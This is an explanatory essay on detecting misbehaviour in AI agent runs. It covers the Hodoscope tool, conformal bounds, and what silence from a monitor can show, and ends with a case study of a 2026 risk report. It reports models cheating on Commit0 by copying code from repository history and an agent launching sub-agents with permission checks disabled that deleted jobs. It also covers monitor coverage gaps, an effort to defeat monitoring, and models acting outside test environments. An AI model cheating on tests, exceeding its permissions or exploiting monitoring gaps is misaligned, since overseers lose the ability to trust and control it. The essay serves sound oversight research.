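Hodoscope reduced the amount of reading, compared with going in random order, by a factor of 6 on Commit0, about 10 on iQuest and 23 on ImpossibleBench. The summaries helped most on iQuest. Hodoscope did not need the best language models, and processing the 11,855 actions in the iQuest comparison cost about $35 with the default ones.

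The evidence for the central idea, comparing groups, is less consistent. Without the comparison, the program favours actions that are common in the target group, whether or not other groups share them. It still ranked a case of cheating first on Commit0 and fourth on iQuest. On Commit0, 163 of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions searched the history, so the cheating formed a large cluster by itself. The comparison made a big difference only on ImpossibleBench, where the clear cases were 1.1% of actions. Even there, the results without it varied widely, averaging 62 with a standard deviation of 72.

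The results for the top 20 actions support the comparison somewhat more. On Commit0, the top 20 included an average of 5.6 cases of cheating when the comparison was used and 3.7 when it wasn't. On ImpossibleBench, the averages were 1.2 and 0.5. On iQuest, both were 1.3.

The method that looked for outliers from other groups' clusters also compared groups, but it did worse than random on iQuest, even though Zhong and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its best settings. They suggest that it cannot distinguish a one-off oddity from a concentrated habit, since both lie outside the other groups' clusters. Hodoscope favours the habit, but they acknowledge that misbehaviour in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster.

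The savings also depend on knowing which group to inspect, because each count covers only the list for the group known to cheat. A reviewer who suspected no model in particular would have to read 15 lists on Commit0, one per model. That would still be little reading, but reading at random also took little effort, finding the first case within 100 actions on average in all three tests. A bigger saving would matter most for much rarer faults, which these tests did not include.

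A reviewer can give the discoveries to an automated judge, but this doesn't always help. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to a judge's instructions and tested four models on ImpossibleBench. AUROC rose from 0.619 to 0.684 for the weakest model, GPT-4o-mini, but fell from 0.967 to 0.926 for the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini's detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate also dropped, from 86% to 58%. The examples may have focused it on particular tricks at the expense of others, much as training on a narrow choice of anomalies did with the radio data.

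### The Commit0 scores

The scores from before and after the repair show how widespread the fault was. Zhong and colleagues give them as percentages and do not state the number of tasks. Every score is close to a multiple of one sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks, and the table converts the percentages to task counts on that assumption.

| Model | Before repair | After repair | Tasks before | Tasks after |
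|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 8 | 3 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 10 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 5 | 3 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 3 | 1 |

MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks, and the other four models lost two each. If those four also copied from the history, as Zhong and colleagues conclude, the comparison group had the same fault that the comparison was meant to detect.

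The evidence of copying is strong for MiniMax-M2.5. The researchers read examples in which it copied the original code, and its running time rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds once it could no longer do so. MiniMax-M2.1's running time rose by a similar factor, from 826 to 2,947 seconds. For the other three models, the published evidence is mainly a two-task drop.

An agent's results can vary between attempts, and Zhong and colleagues do not report repeated runs. Suppose a second attempt changed the result on two tasks, with each change equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Both would be losses a quarter of the time. It would be unusual for several models to have two losses each, unless the researchers had listed those models because their scores had fallen. A count of history searches for each model would settle the question, but they give one only for MiniMax-M2.5.

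It is also risky to approve runs just because they pass. If the three tasks that MiniMax-M2.5 solved after the repair were among the eight it had solved before, five of those eight passes depended on the exposed history. A detector built with those eight passing runs as its reference set would have treated searching the history as normal.

### Faults that every group shares

Hodoscope could find the fault in MiniMax-M2.5, even though other models shared it, because the formula subtracts the average density of the other groups. If a share $s$ of those groups copy from the history at the same density as the target group, and the rest never do, the density difference is $1-s$ times the target group's density. If four of the 14 other models had copied as often as MiniMax-M2.5, 71% of the signal would have remained. They probably copied less often, which would have left more.

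The same cheating could have been much harder to see with a different comparison group. If the researchers had compared MiniMax-M2.5 only with the other four affected models, detection would have depended on how much more often it copied than they did. If all 15 models had copied equally often, the difference would have been zero. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that the advantage over random reading shrinks when a fault is equally common in every group.

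Comparing a model's actions across tasks can sometimes reveal what comparing models misses, and vice versa. If every model exploits the same benchmark, comparing one model's actions there with its actions on other benchmarks, where the exploit isn't available, may reveal it. Comparing tasks would miss a habit that a model shows on every task, but comparing models could find it if other models lack it. Neither comparison would expose a habit that all the models have on all the tasks.

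Runs by a single fleet of agents are a poor substitute for separate groups, because agents that share a model, a task or a means of communication can go wrong together. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined a July 2026 incident in which about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. A detector that treated the majority as normal would have flagged the roughly 500 agents that did not take part. Scoring each agent by its distance from the fleet's average would have had the same result. If participation is recorded as 1 and non-participation as 0, the average is about 0.58, so participants are 0.42 from the average and non-participants are 0.58 from it.

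## When silence from a detector shows that a problem is absent

If a company runs a detector for a month and confirms no problems, that is evidence that none occurred only if the company knows how often the detector catches the problem when it occurs. The reference set alone can't show this. It shows how normal items score, so the company can use it to limit false alarms, but not to estimate how often the detector misses a problem.

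### The guarantee from a clean reference set

The strongest guarantee available from normal examples alone uses the *conformal p-value*, which ranks a new item among the $n$ reference items:

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of reference scores at least as high as the new item's}}{n+1}.$$

Suppose $n=99$. If three reference items score at least as high as the new one, its p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. The lowest possible value is 0.01, which a new item gets only if it scores higher than all 99.

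Suppose the new item is normal and *exchangeable* with the reference items, meaning that their order carries no information, as when somebody draws all 100 at random from one population. Each of the 100 is then equally likely to have the highest score, so the new item has it 1% of the time, and a detector that flags p-values of 0.01 or less has a false alarm rate of 1%. In general, a normal item has at most probability $\alpha$ of getting a p-value of $\alpha$ or less. This holds for any kind of score, whether or not the scores follow a bell curve. However, the builder must fix the score without using these reference items, as *ConfHit* (2026), a paper on generative design, points out.

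The 1% false alarm rate is an average over all the reference sets the builder might have drawn. With 99 items, about one set in twenty gives a rate above 3%. With 999 items, about one in twenty gives a rate above 1.6%. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) develops stricter p-values that account for the particular reference set, and a limit on the false alarm rate that holds for every threshold at once.

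A guaranteed false alarm rate doesn't limit how many anomalies the detector misses. If the builder replaced the score with a random number, the new item would still be exchangeable with the reference items and the false alarm rate would still be 1%, but the detection rate would be 1% too. A detector with a 1% threshold also never flags anything if its reference set has 98 items or fewer, because the lowest possible p-value is then above 0.01.

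The guarantee also depends on where the new items come from. Night sessions are not exchangeable with day sessions, so if the p-values are based on day sessions, the guarantee does not cover night sessions.

### Hidden anomalies raise the threshold

A contaminated reference set makes silence more likely and less informative. Suppose the set has $n_0$ normal items and $n_1$ hidden anomalies. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that the false alarm rate is then at most

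$$\alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1-\alpha-\bar F_1\big),$$

where $\bar F_1$ is the share of the hidden anomalies expected to score at or below the threshold. If the score works reasonably well, many of them lie above it, and the false alarm rate drops below its target.

As with the company's unnoticed bulk copying, hidden anomalies in the reference data raise the threshold, so the detector misses more anomalies. Suppose the 20 highest-scoring of 1,000 reference items are hidden anomalies. With a 1% target, the detector flags a new item only if it scores above the tenth-highest reference item, which is itself an anomaly. A new anomaly of the same kind is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 21st among these anomalies. Its chance of ranking in the top ten and being flagged is therefore 10/21, so the detector misses about half of such anomalies. If the 20 were removed from the reference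 data, it would catch nearly all of them.

The formula limits the false alarm rate in this example to about 0.1%, a tenth of the target. An operator who watched only the number of false alarms would think the detector had become more precise.

The formula also covers hidden anomalies that score low, as an attacker might arrange. The false alarm rate can then exceed its target, but only slightly. If all 20 hidden anomalies scored below the threshold, the limit would be 1.02%. As long as the score is fixed, contamination can therefore reduce detection far more than it can raise the limit on false alarms.

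Bashari and colleagues warn against simply deleting the highest-scoring reference items. Some of those items are unusual but normal, and without them the threshold is too low. In their method, Label-Trim, a person checks a limited number of the highest-scoring items and removes only the confirmed anomalies. They tested it with 50 checks and a target false alarm rate of 1%, using CIFAR-10 photographs as the normal items and six other image collections as the anomalies. The last two columns give the detection rate as a multiple of the rate without cleaning.

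| Contamination | False alarms, no cleaning | False alarms, highest scores deleted | False alarms, Label-Trim | Detection, Label-Trim | Detection, perfect cleaning |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 1.52 | 1.55 |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 1.79 | 1.96 |

Fifty checks recovered most of the lost detection, but not when they were used to build a small clean set from randomly chosen items. Such a set can't produce a p-value below 1/51, which is too high for this target, so the detector flagged nothing.

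The experiments used datasets with known labels, so the checks were always right. In practice, Label-Trim needs someone who can recognise an anomaly on inspection. That is plausible for a fraudulent payment, but much less so for a language model's deception, where researchers disagree about the labels.

### What "nothing found" supports

Suppose that an operator draws 10,000 runs at random from everything an AI agent did, reviews every alarm and confirms no case. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, meaning the share of runs that have the problem, and let $d$ be the detection rate. Each run produces a confirmed case with probability $\pi d$, so the probability of confirming none is

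$$(1-\pi d)^{10{,}000}.$$

This falls below 5% once $\pi d$ exceeds about 0.03%. The 95% upper bound on the prevalence is therefore

$$\pi \le \frac{0.03\%}{d}.$$

The hypothetical deception probe tested against chat has a detection rate of 95%, which gives a bound of 0.032%. The real probe caught 18.9% of falsified reports at its strictest threshold, which gives a bound of 0.16%. If the detection rate is unknown, there is no useful bound, because a detector that never flags anything would have given the same result.

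A detector lets people read far fewer runs. With a false alarm rate of 1%, reviewers read about 100 of the 10,000 runs. To reach a bound of 0.03% without a detector, they would have to read all of them and recognise every case.

Even the better bound, a prevalence of 0.032%, does not show that the problem is absent. An operator with a million runs a day could still have 320 bad ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on the harm. It probably is if the problem is a badly formatted report, but not if it is an agent attacking other people's computers.

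The false alarm rate does not appear in the bound because the reviewers have dismissed the false alarms. Reviewers' mistakes do affect the bound, because $d$ has to cover the whole process from the run to the confirmed case. If reviewers recognise only 80% of the real cases they see, a detection rate of 18.9% falls to about 15%, and the bound rises to 0.2%. The automated judge that labelled a search of a project's history "routine" would have dismissed a correct alarm in this way.

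The 18.9% detection rate is also an estimate. If the true rate is about 9%, the lower end of the confidence interval, the upper bound on the prevalence rises to about 0.33%. Either limit could be wrong, so the combined statement has a confidence of at least 92.5%, not 95%.

### Correcting an alarm rate for errors

Some detectors raise too many alarms for anyone to review. The operator can then try to work out the prevalence from the alarm rate $a$, the share of all runs that the detector flags. With a false alarm rate of $f$,

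$$a = \pi d + (1-\pi) f, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \pi = \frac{a-f}{d-f}.$$

Suppose the detector flags 1.5% of runs and has a detection rate of 90%. If the false alarm rate is 1%, the prevalence is 0.5/89, or 0.56%. If the false alarm rate is 2%, the formula gives −0.57%, which is impossible. Unless it arose by chance, a negative answer means that the false alarm rate is wrong for this traffic.

When a problem is rare, nearly all the alarms are false, and a small error in $f$ can be larger than the prevalence. Such errors are easy to make because a rate measured on one group of people may not hold for another, as the tests of essay detectors showed. The company that expected 1% false alarms got 7.7% because of its night shift. With a detection rate of 95%, it would conclude that 7.1% of its sessions are thefts when none are.

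An operator who knows the detection rate $d$ but not the false alarm rate $f$ can still put an upper bound on the prevalence. Since $f$ can't be below zero, the prevalence can't exceed $a/d$, which is about 1.7% in the first example.

### A lower bound but no upper bound

The reverse case, in which the operator knows the false alarm rate but not the detection rate, is the usual one for anomaly detection. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, worked out what is possible with a clean reference set and an unlabelled sample from actual use. For any detector, they show that

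$$\pi \ge \frac{a-f}{1-f}.$$

This is the previous formula with a detection rate of 1, the highest possible. If 1.5% of the runs raise alarms and the false alarm rate is 1%, at least 0.51% of the runs are anomalous. Added margins for sampling error make the bound hold with a chosen level of confidence. With more data and suitably flexible detectors, the bound approaches the smallest share of anomalies that could explain how the two samples differ. An operator can therefore show, without any labelled examples, that anomalies exist.

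The method can even detect anomalies among items that look ordinary. A single bad run that resembles common honest runs will go unnoticed, but many such runs will make that type more frequent in the unlabelled sample than in the reference set. However, the method also counts harmless differences. For the company with the night shift, the formula would give a lower bound of 6.8%, made up entirely of honest work missing from the reference set.

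Blanchard and colleagues then prove that the only upper bound on the share of anomalies that works for all distributions is the trivial one of 100%, so "we can never be sure that there are no novelties". This is because anomalies can be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal items. Suppose one honest run in a million contains a certain command, and compromised runs never contain it but otherwise look exactly like honest ones. A sample of 10,000 runs would almost certainly lack the command whether no runs were compromised or half of them were.

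The theorem applies only when the normal distribution includes events of arbitrarily small probability, as any continuous measurement does. If items come in a finite number of kinds, a useful upper bound can exist, because a large enough sample can include every kind many times. This might work for a log with a dozen possible entries, but probably not for the full text of an agent's work.

The bound of $0.03\%/d$ is consistent with the theorem because a detection rate is information about the anomalies, and the theorem covers operators who have no such information. The theorem does mean that this information must come from outside the reference set and the unlabelled sample, however large they are.

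### Limits on learning from normal examples

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied whether a builder with enough normal examples, and no anomalous ones, could train a detector that works. They call detection *learnable* if some training method, given more and more normal examples, approaches the lowest error that any detector in a given family could reach. The same method must do this for every pair of normal and anomalous distributions under consideration.

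If those pairs include all possible distributions, detection is not learnable for any family that offers a real choice about what to flag, because honest and bad runs can overlap. Suppose 20% of honest runs look exactly like 20% of bad runs, and the rest are easy to tell apart. If a share $\pi$ of all runs is bad, passing the ambiguous runs gives a total error of $0.2\pi$, and flagging them gives $0.2(1-\pi)$. Passing them is therefore better only when bad runs are a minority. Normal examples contain no information about $\pi$, so no method that learns from them alone can always make the right choice.

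An operator who knows that bad runs are rare can pass ambiguous runs. If 1% of runs are bad, the total error is then only 0.2%, even though the detector misses a fifth of the bad runs. Knowing that a problem is rare therefore helps to minimise total error, but not to show that the problem is absent.

Fang and colleagues prove in a second impossibility result that detection can be unlearnable even when normal and anomalous items never overlap. For detectors built on a standard type of neural network, they find that detection is learnable in such cases only if the number of possible inputs is finite. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends the impossibility results to the AUROC, which measures performance across all thresholds, so choosing a threshold is not the only obstacle.

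These are worst-case results, so detectors may still work on particular problems. The same papers give conditions under which detection is learnable, and conclude that it is learnable for images that clearly differ from the normal ones in both content and style. This fits the benchmark results, in which far anomalies were easier to detect than near ones. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, call the existing theory highly pessimistic. They distinguish uniform from non-uniform learnability. Roughly, uniform learnability requires one amount of data to be enough for every case, while non-uniform learnability lets the amount depend on the case. Under the weaker, non-uniform requirement, several of the negative results become positive, and the paper provides algorithms for the learnable cases.

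That is encouraging for someone building a detector, but less useful for certifying that a problem is absent, because an operator who doesn't know which case applies may not know when the reference set is large enough.

### Conditions for a certificate

To certify that a problem is rarer than some limit, an operator has to sample runs at random from actual use. Every run needs a known chance of being selected, and unlogged runs can't be selected at all. If 5% of runs are unlogged, all of them could be bad, so the upper bound becomes about 5% even if the rest look clean. Runs from the same customer also may not be independent. If 10,000 runs come from 100 customers and the problem depends on the customer, the bound is about 3% divided by the detection rate.

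Someone then has to check the alarms against evidence the detector did not use, because a reviewer who reads the same summary as the detector may repeat its mistakes. Better evidence might be a bank record, the actual state of a mailbox, or a second test with the opportunity to cheat removed, as with Commit0.

The detection rate has to be measured on cases that are independent of the detector's design. If the builder makes the test cases by the same procedure as the training cases, as in the tests on altered agent runs, the measured rate may apply only to that procedure. Cases found through complaints or visible damage are more independent, but they are probably easier to notice than the cases everyone missed. An operator could supplement them by having outsiders stage the problem in live traffic without telling the reviewers. The test doesn't need a huge number of cases, since a detector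 that catches all of 30 independent cases has a detection rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence.

That rate applies to the mixture of cases in the test. Suppose the test covers ten kinds of misconduct equally, and the detector catches every case of nine kinds and none of the tenth. Its average detection rate is 90%, which gives a bound of 0.033% if real misconduct has the same mixture, but there is no bound for the tenth kind alone. A certificate should name the kinds of problem it covers.

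Finally, the conditions have to stay the same for as long as the operator relies on the certificate, because a sample only supports a claim about the period it came from. A new model, tool or group of users can change both the prevalence and the detection rate, and so can people who learn how the detector works. An operator who keeps sampling also has to keep testing the detection rate. Otherwise, a fall in confirmed cases could mean either that the problem has become rarer or that the detector has become worse at finding it.

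### A claim of no misuse in a 2026 risk report

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a risk report in August 2026 that includes an inference from silence. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary published on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes the circumstances. From May 2025 to April 2026, contractors who supplied human feedback used Anthropic's models without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests. About 50,000 people took part, in about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also stopped the logging of their flags, so nobody saw any alarms.

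Anthropic later used its Sonnet 5 model as a classifier to search the transcripts it had retained. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the search flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

Searching the retained transcripts is better than drawing a small sample from them, and reviewing the flagged ones deals with the false alarms. But the commentary does not give the classifier's detection rate. If Anthropic had retained and searched every exchange, and the classifier's misses were independent, finding nothing at a detection rate of 18.9% would still be compatible with up to 14 harmful exchanges at 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, the number would be 298. Both are tiny shares of 133 million, but with biological weapons the number of cases matters more than the share.

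Anthropic also argues that meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated interaction over weeks. This makes the classifier's silence stronger evidence that no such help was given, if each exchange is an independent chance of detection. With a 10% chance per exchange, someone who needed 100 exchanges would go undetected about 0.003% of the time. But if the classifier has a blind spot for the way that person writes, it could miss all 100. The argument therefore requires a detection rate for whole campaigns, including disguised ones.

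According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic also published Claude's criticisms of the report, including that one section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair.

Sampling is relevant to the report's figures on monitoring inside the company. ai.rud.is lists the share of each kind of traffic that automated monitors examined.

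| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---:|
| Output with extended reasoning, from common agent scaffolds | 100% |
| Other output with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
| Consequential tool calls from common coding scaffolds | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Monitoring a small random share of runs can be enough to estimate how common a problem is. A random 0.2% of five million runs is 10,000 runs, enough for the bound of $0.03\%/d$. But a sample this small will probably miss individual incidents. If ten runs were bad, even a perfect monitor that examined 0.2% of all runs would have only about a 2% chance of seeing any of the ten. According to the commentary, all the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of the risk from misaligned models occurred in traffic monitored at a rate of 0.2%.

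Some runs could never have been selected. In one incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. The employee's use of AI was neither logged nor covered by the automated monitors. The agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic learned of the incident from the deletion. It believes that the agent that deleted the jobs meant to delete only its own, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

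Other incidents went unnoticed for longer. In a letter to Anthropic, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, describes evaluations in which models took harmful actions outside the test environment. According to the letter, Anthropic said that the earliest incident took place in April 2026 and that nobody detected it for about three months. Anthropic started to review its transcripts two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Whether or not the office is right, the lack of alarms in May and June did not show that no incident had occurred.

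Anthropic did not treat the absence of alarms as proof of safety in its overall assessment. It raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", although it thought its formal arguments probably still supported "very low". Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published at the end of August, that it has extended monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. This makes it more likely that a monitor will examine a bad run, but does not show how often the monitor would recognise one. The best evidence on that in the commentary is a METR staff member's three-week attempt to defeat the monitoring system in February and March. The attempt uncovered several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed, but a list of weaknesses does not give the detection rate that a bound requires.
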